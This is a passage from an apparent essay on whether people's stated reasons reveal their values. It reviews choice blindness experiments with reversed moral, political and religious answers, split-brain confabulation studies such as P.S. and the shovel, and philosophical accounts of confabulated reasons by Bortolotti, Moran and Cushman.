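Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Eighty-one of them rated general principles, such as whether promoting citizens' welfare is more important than protecting their personal integrity. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is right to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave.

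The two-page questionnaire was on a clipboard. The statements people rated were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page, covering reversed versions of the same statements. When a participant folded this page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off. When she turned back to the first page, her ratings were unchanged but were now next to the reversed statements. If she had given a 9 to the statement that the government ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale, her 9 was now next to the statement that it ought to be permitted.

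The experimenter then asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed. After she read each statement, he put her position back to her ("so you do agree that..."), which gave her a second chance to notice the reversal. The researchers left out answers at the midpoint of the scale, because reversing the statement doesn't change a neutral answer.

People immediately caught 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. Including reversals they only later said they had noticed, the totals were about 44% and 50%. Hall and colleagues had expected principles to be harder to catch, since an abstract principle leaves more room for exceptions. But the difference in immediate detection came from politically active people, who caught reversed issues more often than reversed principles. For everyone else, the level of abstraction seemed to make no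 difference. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Those who noticed a problem assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

People were more likely to catch a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement. The correlation between strength of opinion and immediate detection was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for issues. Even so, people missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

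The link between strength of opinion and noticing the reversal is hard to interpret because the trick changed strong answers more than mild ones. It turned a 9 into a 1, but a 6 only into a 4. Hall and colleagues point out that people with strong opinions might not have noticed more often if every answer had moved the same distance.

Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged where each speaker stood on the 9-point scale. For reversals that people had let pass, the raters' judgments correlated at 0.71 with the position shown on the altered page. When an altered answer was favourable, people argued more strongly for it the more favourable it was. At least once, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough for all three raters to agree.

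These results don't fit easily with Haidt's view that people reach moral verdicts through gut feelings and come up with reasons later. Participants did give their reasons later, as he would expect. But Hall and colleagues ask why, if people had a gut feeling about a statement, the reversed version didn't feel wrong when they read it aloud.

### Voters in a Swedish election

Single moral opinions might be easy to reverse because people rarely have to act on them, so Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) studied voting in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. Late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, they asked 160 intending voters to mark their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservative coalition. Participants then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as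 raising petrol tax.

While 113 of these people were answering, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy of the form with answers favouring the coalition they opposed. He stuck his version over their answers by sleight of hand and asked them to explain some of the ratings. Then he laid a colour-coded sheet over the form, and together they counted the answers favouring each side. Finally, he asked them to comment on the total and to mark their voting intention again. The other 47 people went through the same steps with their own answers.

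The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked each person to explain four of them. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of people corrected none. Those who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their political views, were no more likely to make a correction. Because so few people corrected enough answers to restore their original balance, 92% ended up with a total favouring the side they had opposed, and all of them accepted it as their own.

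Their voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 mm towards the altered total, while those of the control group moved by 1.7 mm towards their real one. Of the people with altered answers, 10% switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from being undecided to supporting one. The researchers' headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides also includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The trick seems to have changed the broad position of about a third of the voters, which is still far more than the roughly 10% whom the polls counted as undecided.

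These voters may have been responding to the altered form itself rather than persuading themselves by arguing. A voter who believed the form had what looked like good evidence that she agreed with the other side on most of the issues, so it would be reasonable for her to reconsider her vote. Consistent with this, people's voting intentions shifted further when the altered total was more lopsided. About half of those whose intentions didn't shift explained that they identified with a side or had voted for it before.

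### Argentine voters and their confidence

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians approached 56 people in Buenos Aires and altered their answers on 12 political issues. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to explain, a higher share than in the Swedish study, but most still missed at least one.

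None of the participants with a preferred candidate switched, although the altered totals favoured the other one. At the rate the Swedes changed sides, we would expect five or six of the 56 to have done so. Participants said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. People can therefore accept a false record of their opinions on particular issues without changing their vote.

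The researchers also ran the experiment online, and 3,106 people finished it. Of these, 2,472 had two answers altered and 634 had none. Participants saw four of their answers, one at a time, and said how confident they were in each and whether they wanted to change it. Altered answers always appeared just on the other side of the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale. People asked to change 45% of the altered answers. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered ones, so a few of the requests to change altered answers were probably ordinary changes of mind.

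At the end, the program told participants that a complex algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was weaker than the Swedish one because participants saw only two altered answers and couldn't check the algorithm's total.

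People asked to change about 85% of the altered answers in which they had little confidence, and about 5% of those in which they were highly confident. Some people also seemed uneasy about altered answers they let stand. Of the 816 people who changed neither of their two altered answers, 60% were less confident in that pair than in the unaltered pair.

People tend to be less sure of mild opinions, and every altered answer looked mild, so this difference alone is weak evidence. The researchers also compared altered answers that people had accepted with unaltered answers near the same points on the scale. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for the altered answers and 80 for the unaltered ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and suggest that a part of the brain monitors our explanations of our choices without our awareness.

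The comparison suggests that people responded differently to opinions that weren't theirs. But the researchers use "unconscious" to mean only that people didn't ask to change the answer. Some may have had a conscious doubt and continued anyway. Wider pupils after an unreported swap likewise don't show whether the person was aware of it. A six-point gap between averages would also do little to help a listener judge whether a particular answer was genuine.

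### Religious belief

Religious belief is a harder test because many people build their lives around it. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. In three studies, a substantial share of participants accepted and justified the reversed answers. Religious people were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals.

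Participants' religious attitudes had moved towards the false answers when the researchers measured them again. The shift was more than one standard deviation (d > 1), which psychologists consider a large effect. For instance, people who had been told they were more religious than they'd said now gave more religious answers. This shift is larger than researchers usually find after swapping faces, so the effect doesn't seem to disappear when the subject is important.

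### Later choices between faces

If people were only playing along with the experimenter, a swap should have little effect on what they choose later, when no answers are being swapped. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, swapped three of each person's choices, and later showed them all the pairs again. People chose the same face 93% of the time when their first choice had not been swapped and 57% of the time when it had. When they hadn't reported the swap, the figure was only 44%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

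At the end, participants also rated each face separately on a 10-point scale. When there had been no swap, they rated the faces they had originally chosen an average of 1.2 points higher than the ones they had rejected. After a swap, the average difference was only 0.2 points. The researchers also compared the pairs by which face they had presented as the participant's choice, whether or not it really was, and found a fairly large effect on the ratings (d = 0.73).

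A comparison of two groups of only 20 people each suggests that believing they had chosen a rejected face affected people's later choices more than spending longer looking at it. The researchers openly handed one group the faces they had rejected and let them look for ten seconds. These people later repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been tricked into explaining why they chose the rejected face.

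Taya and colleagues raise another problem with these ratings. The experimenter always asked people to rate the supposedly chosen face first, immediately after they had explained the choice, and this rating could have influenced the later one. In their own study, they collected all the ratings in a separate task about six minutes after the choices, and again online an average of 16 days later. They also included choices that nobody had to explain, so they could tell whether explaining a real choice changed people's preferences too.

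The table shows how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| | About six minutes later | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, but gave no reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gave reasons for the face they chose | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Gave reasons for the face they rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Giving reasons strengthened people's preference for whichever face they were discussing. After a swap, though, they still liked their original choice better on average. The effect had disappeared two weeks later, but only 25 people completed the second set of ratings, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

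### Political opinions a week later

Changes to political opinions lasted longer than changes to preferences for faces. In the first of two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people to rate 12 political statements on a tablet. The program then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint of the scale. Half the participants only read out their positions, and the other half also explained them. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button, and the experimenter pointed this out if they hesitated. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers.

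Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week, before the researchers told them about the trick. The table gives the share of these ratings that were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original rating.

| | Minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% |
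| Unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |

The top row may exaggerate the effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration if they had been unsure of their answer, and unsure people may change their minds more easily. Combining accepted and corrected answers avoids this problem because the program chose at random which answers to alter. About 43% of all altered answers had changed sides after a few minutes and 26% after a week, compared with 11% and 12% of unaltered ones. On the 100-point scale, altering an answer moved people's later ratings by an average of about 13 points at first and 5 points after a week.

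This resembles Bem and McConnell's finding that people who adopted a new opinion thought they had always held it, except that here the researchers gave people a false record of their opinion.

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether arguing for a false answer made people believe it. A few minutes after accepting a false answer, people had moved further from their original view than people did after correcting one, by about 17 points if they had only read out their position and about 26 points if they had also given reasons. This suggests that giving reasons strengthened the change, but that much of it happened without any argument.

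People who had to give reasons corrected 53% of the alterations and the others 44%, which weakens the comparison. That difference could be due to chance, but explaining an answer may also have helped some people with firmer views notice the alteration. The people who still accepted an answer after explaining it would then be easier to influence. When the researchers counted every altered answer, accepted or not, the extra shift from giving reasons was only 3 points and not statistically significant. They report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result among accepted answers, but repeating the experiment wouldn't remove the selection problem.

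### Weak opinions or overwritten values

One explanation is that the original answers never expressed firm values. People often answer survey questions they haven't thought about, and someone who picks a 7 on the spot may be equally happy to defend a 3. If so, these experiments show little about values. Another explanation is that participants did hold a real value, but seeing the false record, or arguing for it, replaced that value with a new one. This would be more worrying, because asking people for their reasons could change the values those reasons are supposed to reveal.

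How often people noticed the reversals, and which ones they noticed, gives some support to the first explanation. In most of the moral and political studies, people noticed 40% to 60% of the reversals, and they did better when their opinions were stronger. In the Argentine online study, they noticed about 25% when they had barely agreed or disagreed with a statement, and over 40 percentage points more when they had felt strongest. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confident. Argentine voters also tended to notice reversals on the subjects that defined their side. Government supporters were better at noticing reversed answers about welfare and the distribution of wealth, and opposition voters were better at noticing those about corruption.

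In the Swedish moral survey, people missed nearly a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to trick people about statements they very strongly agree with, but neither that survey's figures nor their own support so strong a claim. People might also notice reversals of extreme answers more easily because the change is larger, and so more obvious, whether or not those answers express deeper values. However, in the Swedish election study, the answers people corrected had not been moved further than the ones they let pass, which counts against this explanation.

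In *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) measured how extreme each attitude was, how central it was to the person, and how committed the person was to it. People corrected 58% of the altered answers, and only extremity predicted which ones they corrected. If people noticed reversals because they threatened a value, centrality and commitment should have predicted correction too, so it is risky to treat a missed reversal as proof that someone didn't care.

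The stability of people's unaltered answers also suggests that they had real opinions. In the 2018 experiment, 88% of these answers were on the same side of the scale a week later, and people answering at random would have changed sides far more often. Hall and colleagues add that the moral survey covered some of the most visible issues in Sweden, and that if missing a reversal shows that an opinion isn't real, we would have to dismiss most of what surveys measure as well. That would be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the opinions were real, so the week-long stability is better evidence.

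The evidence that values were replaced is even weaker. Most of the reversed political answers that participants accepted had returned to their original side within a week, even though nobody had yet told participants about the trick. The Argentine voters kept their candidates. The experiments also can't show whether the remaining changes would last for months or affect what people did.

I think it more likely that many participants had stable opinions but also cared about things that supported the other side. Someone can value both privacy and protection from terrorism, and usually oppose surveillance. If a form shows that she supported it, she can defend that answer by citing her real concern about terrorism. This would explain why people argued so fluently for the reversed answer and why many gradually returned to their original opinion. It would also mean that a person's opinion about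 a policy can be reversed without a change in their values.

To test this, researchers could tell people about the reversal and ask which position they would stand by and which of their arguments they still accepted. Hall and colleagues came close to this when they told the Swedish voters about the trick. Some who had kept their voting intention were relieved, including one who said, "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!"

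## The split-brain interpreter and how far it generalizes

The voters who defended reversed opinions had marked their real ones only minutes before, so many could probably still have remembered them. In split-brain patients, researchers can prompt an action through one half of the brain while the half that produces speech gets no information about the prompt. Some patients explain the action anyway. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who has studied these patients since the 1960s, thinks their explanations show how everyone explains their own behaviour. If he is right, the explanations support Premise 3, that everyday justifications come from the same process as the mistaken ones.

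### What the operation separates

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's left and right hemispheres. Epileptic seizures can spread across it, so surgeons have cut it since the 1940s as a last resort. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Splitting the Brain*, the surgeon Donald Wilson did this 20 times between the early 1970s and his death in 1982. The smaller connections between the hemispheres typically stay intact.

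When you look straight at a dot, light from everything to its left falls on the right half of each retina, and nerve fibres from there lead to the right hemisphere. Whatever is to the right of the dot reaches the left hemisphere. This normally makes no difference, because the callosum carries information between the hemispheres and our eyes keep moving. To keep a picture on one side, researchers flash it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short a time for a patient to look towards it.

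Each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand. Most people's language network is mainly in the left hemisphere, so speech usually comes from there, and damage to that side harms language far more than damage to the right. If a picture reaches only a split-brain patient's right hemisphere, she will typically say she saw nothing, yet she can pick out a matching object with her left hand.

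### P.S. and the shovel

The best-known patient is P.S., a right-handed boy. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, report that he had severe convulsions beginning on the left side of his brain at about age two, and uncontrollable seizures from age ten. Surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. Afterwards his right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it could handle words better than any other split-brain patient's.

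The experimenters questioned P.S.'s right hemisphere by saying part of a question aloud and flashing the rest to the left of the dot. When they said "Who blank?" and flashed "are you", he couldn't say what he had seen, but he spelled "Paul" in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they asked in the same way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though in conversation he usually said he would be a draftsman.

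Someone who only listened to P.S. would not have learned about the racing. But it is hard to say whether his hemispheres had different values. When he rated 16 words as good or bad, his right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. About a month later, with a different scale and a partly different list, the two hemispheres' ratings matched exactly on 12 of 16 words. The first result could reflect a bad mood just as well as a lasting disagreement.

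W. W. Norton's *The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization* dates the shovel experiment to a 1978 publication by Gazzaniga and LeDoux.

1. The experimenters flashed a chicken claw to the right of the dot and a snow scene to the left. The claw reached P.S.'s left hemisphere, and the snow scene reached his right.
2. P.S. pointed to related pictures among some cards in front of him. His right hand chose a chicken, to go with the claw. His left hand chose a shovel, to go with the snow.
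3. The experimenters asked why he had chosen them. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

P.S.'s left hemisphere had information about the claw but not the snow, and he could see the cards and where his hands were pointing. Gazzaniga wrote in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that the explanation came "quick as a flash".

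P.S. may have been saying how the shovel related to the picture he had seen, not what caused him to choose it. He was doing a matching task, so, like Swati in Bortolotti's example, he could have misunderstood "why?" as a request for a link between the two, and a dirty chicken shed is a good link.

This is harder to say about the experiments with commands. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient whose right hemisphere could read. When experimenters flashed "stand up" to that hemisphere, he stood up, and when they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." He was explaining his own action, not solving a puzzle, and he cited a need to stretch when the cause was a written command that he couldn't report seeing.

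Split-brain patients don't invent an explanation every time they lack one, and some have admitted that they were baffled. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* describes patients who picked out the right object with their left hand and, when told they were correct, asked how they could have done it without knowing what they had seen. The review *Split-Brain* describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after experimenters flashed the word "Texas" to his right hemisphere. His comments about the drawing showed no insight into why he had made it.

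### What Gazzaniga claims

Gazzaniga claims that a process in the left hemisphere, which he calls the interpreter, produces explanations from whatever information it has, and that this happens in everyone. In Scientific American he describes it as "always hard at work", looking for order and reason even where there is none. In a caption to the shovel picture on a Planetary Society website, he wrote that it is always trying to explain "our actions", a much broader claim than one about P.S. alone.

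The observation is much narrower than Gazzaniga's claim. A few patients did something for a reason that had reached only the right hemisphere, and when asked about it they promptly gave a plausible but wrong explanation. To reach Gazzaniga's claim, we have to assume that the same process operates in people whose corpus callosum is intact. Distrusting everyday reasons on the basis of his claim requires a further assumption, that the process goes wrong about as often when the real reason is available.

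Gazzaniga has some evidence from people who have not had surgery. In one task, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so the best strategy is to guess "top" every time and be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time. That is the score we would expect from someone who guesses "top" on a random 80% of trials:

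0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Gazzaniga reports that when guessing where a light will appear on a screen, the right hemisphere settles on the better strategy, as rats do, while the left looks for a pattern and always has a theory about it when experimenters ask. This suggests that healthy people also find explanations where there are none. But these theories are about the lights, and someone can be wrong about what makes a light come on and still know that she pressed "top" because she expected a run of tops.

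Memory experiments give similar support. When split-brain patients try to recognize what they saw earlier, the left hemisphere produces many false reports and the right does not. Marinsek and colleagues (2014), in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, argue more generally that the left hemisphere explains things to reduce uncertainty, while the right deals with inconsistencies. None of this work measures how often people are wrong about why they chose something.

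### From a few patients to everyone

The patients' speed and apparent confidence support Premise 3. P.S. didn't seem to struggle for an explanation, and if an invented reason can come to mind that easily, people could be inventing reasons routinely without noticing. Healthy people also do something similar when experimenters hide the relevant facts from them. In the Lund studies, participants explained why they had chosen swapped faces much as they explained their real choices.

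However, the split-brain evidence comes from very few people. Discover's *The Last of the Split Brain Patients* reports that about a dozen patients have taken part in most of the research. Most of them could not have taken part in the command experiments, which need a right hemisphere that can read. Gazzaniga says his first three patients were unusual, since most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. LeDoux and colleagues warned that P.S. shows what can exist, not what normally does. His early seizures may well have changed how his brain developed.

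A thesis by Myers (1984) gives reasons for and against treating split-brain patients as representative of people with normal brains. The patients have two working hemispheres, usually without much other damage, and they had the operation long after the hemispheres had developed their separate roles. But there are few of them, they differ from one another, and they had epilepsy for years.

The evidence is also largely anecdotal. Writers on the interpreter often repeat the same handful of remarks, such as those about the chicken shed and the need to stretch. It would be more useful to know how often patients invented a reason and how often they said they had no idea, over a long series of trials scored by an agreed method. Without such a count, we can't tell whether P.S. usually replied the way he did in the famous example.

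P.S. could only have explained the shovel correctly by luck, because the operation had removed the information he needed. His invented answer therefore doesn't show that people also invent answers when they have the information. This is the main problem with generalizing from his case, and a larger sample would not solve it.

### Recent split-brain research

Gazzaniga's reading of the shovel experiment depends on the left hemisphere having no information about the snow. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, cast doubt on how complete this separation is. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't compare objects on the left of the visual field with objects on the right. But they could respond to objects on either side with either hand, and in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded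 that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that one hemisphere could have been cueing the other, since a small movement started by the right hemisphere can give the left a hint about what the right has seen. Gazzaniga had once been fooled by something similar. When he and a colleague flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky over a scraper. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, and the words were combined only in the drawing.

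*Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (Schechter and Bayne, 2021) examines the case of D.D.C., one of Pinto's patients. The review *Split-Brain* concluded that the evidence was insufficient to settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. The interpreter claim depends on whether the patient could report the cause of his action, not on how many consciousnesses he has. In the Scrabble test, P.S. could not name the words flashed to his right hemisphere. Pinto's patients also had their operations decades before the study, according to Discover's report on it, so their brains had much longer to reorganize than P.S.'s.

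Newer patients look more like the classic ones. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, 2025) reports tests of three people with a fully cut callosum and one, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the other. In another, blindfolded patients named objects they were holding. The table shows how many trials each person got right.

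| | NR (fully cut) | TJ (fully cut) | LJ (fully cut) | BT (partly cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, same hand | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Touch, other hand | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Object in right hand | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Object in left hand | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

TJ's results on the touch test are hard to dispute, but some other patients' results are shaky. Bekir and colleagues classify NR as failing to name objects he felt with his left hand and BT as succeeding, though their scores differ by only one object.

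TJ also made a remark similar to P.S.'s. She couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and after some effort she said that there was something wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the remark may have come from the interpreter, but they call the observation anecdotal, and TJ had attempted only two patterns with her right hand. Bad eyesight is also a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know why her hand keeps failing. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she made no guess and insisted that she felt nothing.

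BT's results make it less likely that healthy people are in P.S.'s position. BT could name what was in his left hand with only a small part of his callosum left, at least six years after his operation. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander and colleagues (2025) also used brain scans and found that a remnant this small can support full communication between the hemispheres. If a centimetre of callosum is enough, then when an ordinary person doesn't know why she chose a flat, it's probably not because the information is stuck in her right hemisphere.

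This research has clarified what the operation separates, but it has done little to test the interpreter, because the experiments measured whether patients could detect, match or name things, not how they explained their own actions. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) offers a different account, in which the left hemisphere makes errors once it loses contact with the right hemisphere's attentional resources. If so, the surgery helps cause the invented explanations it seems to reveal, and we should be slow to generalize from them. But the paper is theoretical and includes no new test of patients' explanations.

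### The broken fuel gauge

Suppose a car's fuel gauge is broken and always reads half full. If the tank is equally likely to be at any level, the gauge will be within an eighth of a tank of the truth a quarter of the time. The driver still learns nothing from it, because it would read half full even if the tank were empty.

Suppose someone says that ordinary gauges work the same way. If he cut the wire between a working gauge and its tank and the needle settled at "half full", he would show that a driver can't spot a disconnected gauge by looking at it, which is the kind of problem that Premise 2 describes. But to show that a connected gauge doesn't respond to fuel, he would have to put different amounts of fuel in the tank with the wire intact and find that the needle didn't move.

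P.S.'s operation had kept information about the snow scene from reaching his left hemisphere, which produced his spoken answers. The claw had been shown to that hemisphere, so he could report its role in his choice. He said that he had chosen the chicken to go with the claw, and as far as anyone can tell he was right. His famous answer therefore combines an accurate explanation of that choice with an invented explanation of the choice prompted by the snow scene.

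Gazzaniga could reply that the interpreter produced both. He says it works from whatever information it has, so it should do well when the information is good. That may be true, but it makes Premise 3 much less damaging. The sceptical argument works only if everyday reasons are about as unreliable as the mistaken ones, and the same process can produce answers that differ in reliability. The argument then depends on how often people lack the information they need.

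Healthy people also lack access to some causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have known as little about the influence of position as P.S. knew about the snow. But in the experiments with rental homes, people's reports of what had mattered did vary with their choices.

Researchers could run the missing test on split-brain patients by flashing the snow scene to a randomly chosen hemisphere on each trial and asking about the shovel. If patients mentioned snow whenever the left hemisphere had seen it, and chicken sheds only when it hadn't, their explanations would depend on the real cause when they had access to it. If they talked about chicken sheds either way, the result would support Premise 3 in the way people often think the original experiment does.

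## Whether an invented reason can still express a value

P.S. was wrong about why his left hand had picked the shovel, but he may well have believed that a shovel is the right tool for a dirty chicken shed. Similarly, suppose position sways a shopper's choice between identical pairs of stockings, and she explains it by saying, "The knit is finer." She is wrong about both the knit and the cause of her choice, but she could still care about fine knit and send back anything coarse.

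According to Premise 4, a justification is evidence of a value only to the extent that it reports what caused the choice, so her answer should tell us nothing about her taste in stockings. The stocking and swapped-photograph experiments can't settle whether the premise is right, because the researchers compared people's reasons with the causes of their choices but didn't check whether people cared about the things they named.

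What her answer reveals depends on how she came up with it. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, she reported a plausible reason for liking stockings. But colour, softness and knit are all plausible reasons, so plausibility alone doesn't explain why she said knit. Knit may have come to mind first because she looks for it whenever she buys stockings, or because she had just walked past an advertisement that praised it.

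Bortolotti imagines another shopper, Freya, who chooses a nightgown because it is on the right. She says she chose it because it is softer than the others, which it is. Her explanation is as ill-grounded as the first shopper's, but it doesn't commit her to a false belief about the nightgown. That makes her mistake harder to catch, but it doesn't change what we can infer about her values. Either woman may care about the quality she names or may have said the first sensible thing that occurred to her.

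### Testing whether she cares about knit

The simplest check is to offer a shopper who praised the knit of identical stockings a choice of pairs that really differ, with the finest in a random position, and see which she takes. One choice wouldn't be enough, because most people might prefer the finer pair. Researchers would need to compare shoppers who praised the knit of the identical stockings with shoppers who praised their colour. If the first group would pay £3 extra for a finer knit and the second only £1, the false reason is evidence about the people who gave it. If both would pay £2, it is evidence only of what shoppers in general like.

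The researchers would also need a comparison group that nobody asked for reasons. A shopper who has just said she likes fine knit may buy it next time to be consistent, in which case the question created the preference it seemed to uncover. A delay of some weeks would help show whether the preference lasted. Finally, the researchers could tell her about the effect of position and ask whether she still thinks a finer knit is a good reason to choose one pair over another.

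Bortolotti thinks that if people who had praised the texture of their stockings didn't choose the softest pair next time, it would show that their criteria for choosing stockings were not yet settled. She doesn't think it would show that they lacked self-knowledge, since they knew which pair they had chosen and sincerely endorsed the choice. That is a fair defence of their self-knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn their values, because a criterion they no longer use the next time they choose isn't a value.

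### Reasons as commitments

Some philosophers think that a person who states a reason is often not reporting on her past. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people usually say what they believe by making up their minds. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky rather than search your memory for a belief about rain. Moran calls a statement made this way an avowal, and the speaker takes responsibility for it.

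A stated reason can work similarly. When the tenant says she took the flat because it is close to work, she may be deciding, as she speaks, that being close to work is what makes it a good choice. Her friend can then hold her to that. If she later gives up the short commute for a slightly larger kitchen, he can ask what changed, and she owes him an answer even if the commute had nothing to do with her original choice. On this view, her reason is evidence of a value if she later acts on it. But her friend has to wait to find out whether she does, and some people break their commitments.

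Bortolotti also thinks that reasons can shape later conduct, and says the philosophers Strijbos and de Bruin make this point well. She argues that confabulated reasons help people see themselves as competent and fairly coherent agents. These reasons connect one choice to others and give listeners something to question or correct. People who see themselves as choosing for good reasons may then be more likely to do so. The true explanation ("it must have been where the stockings were lying") would do much less to help a shopper see herself as a discerning customer.

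Bortolotti doesn't claim that these benefits cancel the harms. Confabulators misunderstand their own choices and often pick up other false beliefs along the way. Much of the evidence for the benefits is indirect. For example, she cites a study in which graduates who played down how much their job preferences had changed were more likely to get desirable offers. This is evidence that feeling consistent is useful, but the graduates might have felt consistent without inventing any reasons.

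Bortolotti says that people's preferences vary with their circumstances, and that people hide this from themselves by confabulating. If so, someone who tries to learn a person's values from that person's coherent reasons will think the values more stable than they are.

### Desires inferred from behaviour

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that when people rationalize, they act, then work out what beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. He calls this a "useful fiction". It is a fiction because the person didn't have those beliefs and desires at the time, and instinct, habit or social convention produced the action. It can be useful because instincts, habits and conventions often lead people to do sensible things.

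One of his examples comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids women to eat certain kinds of seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of these foods contain toxins that are especially dangerous to fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them just because it is the custom. A mother who says she avoids the fish because it is dangerous is wrong about her reason. But she now has a true belief about the fish, and can use it to decide that her baby shouldn't eat it either. People can also acquire goals this way. A tennis player who rushes to the net out of habit may say that she wanted to catch her opponent off balance, and from then on she can plan to do it.

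Cushman compares this process to inferring someone's aims from what they do, which researchers often model with Bayes' rule:

P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire).

The first term on the right is how likely the action would be if the person had the desire, and the second is how plausible the desire was beforehand. The second term rules out silly explanations. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows, but what she knows about animals makes that implausible.

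Under this formula, a wish for fine knit and a wish for soft fabric explain the stocking shopper's choice equally well, because the pairs are identical, so her answer has to come from what she already thought she was likely to want. Her invented reason contains information about the values she held before she chose if she judged this from her own history, but not if she judged it from what shoppers generally want. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that outsiders give the same explanations suggests that people often rely on general ideas, at least when they have no strong feelings about the goods.

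Cushman also claims that people adopt the desires they infer. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between Greece and Thailand as holiday destinations. People came to like a country more if they thought they had chosen it. Because they hadn't really chosen, their new ratings can't simply have reflected a preference that had guided the choice. As with the lasting changes after swapped answers, a false record seems to have changed what people wanted. But the experiment measured how much people liked each country, so it doesn't show that someone who says she chose Greece for the food will care more about food afterwards.

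Thomas and Sarnecka challenge the theory in a commentary on Cushman's article, arguing that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the strength of the evidence that people rationalize as Cushman describes.

Even if Cushman is right, people may adopt desires that they would reject after thinking about them, because by "useful" he means that the desires tend to promote biological fitness. The theory also works best when the original behaviour was sensible, such as a habit of avoiding toxic fish. A tendency to take the last pair of stockings on the table probably isn't sensible, so a shopper who infers a love of fine knit from it has learned nothing useful.

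### When giving reasons changes the preference

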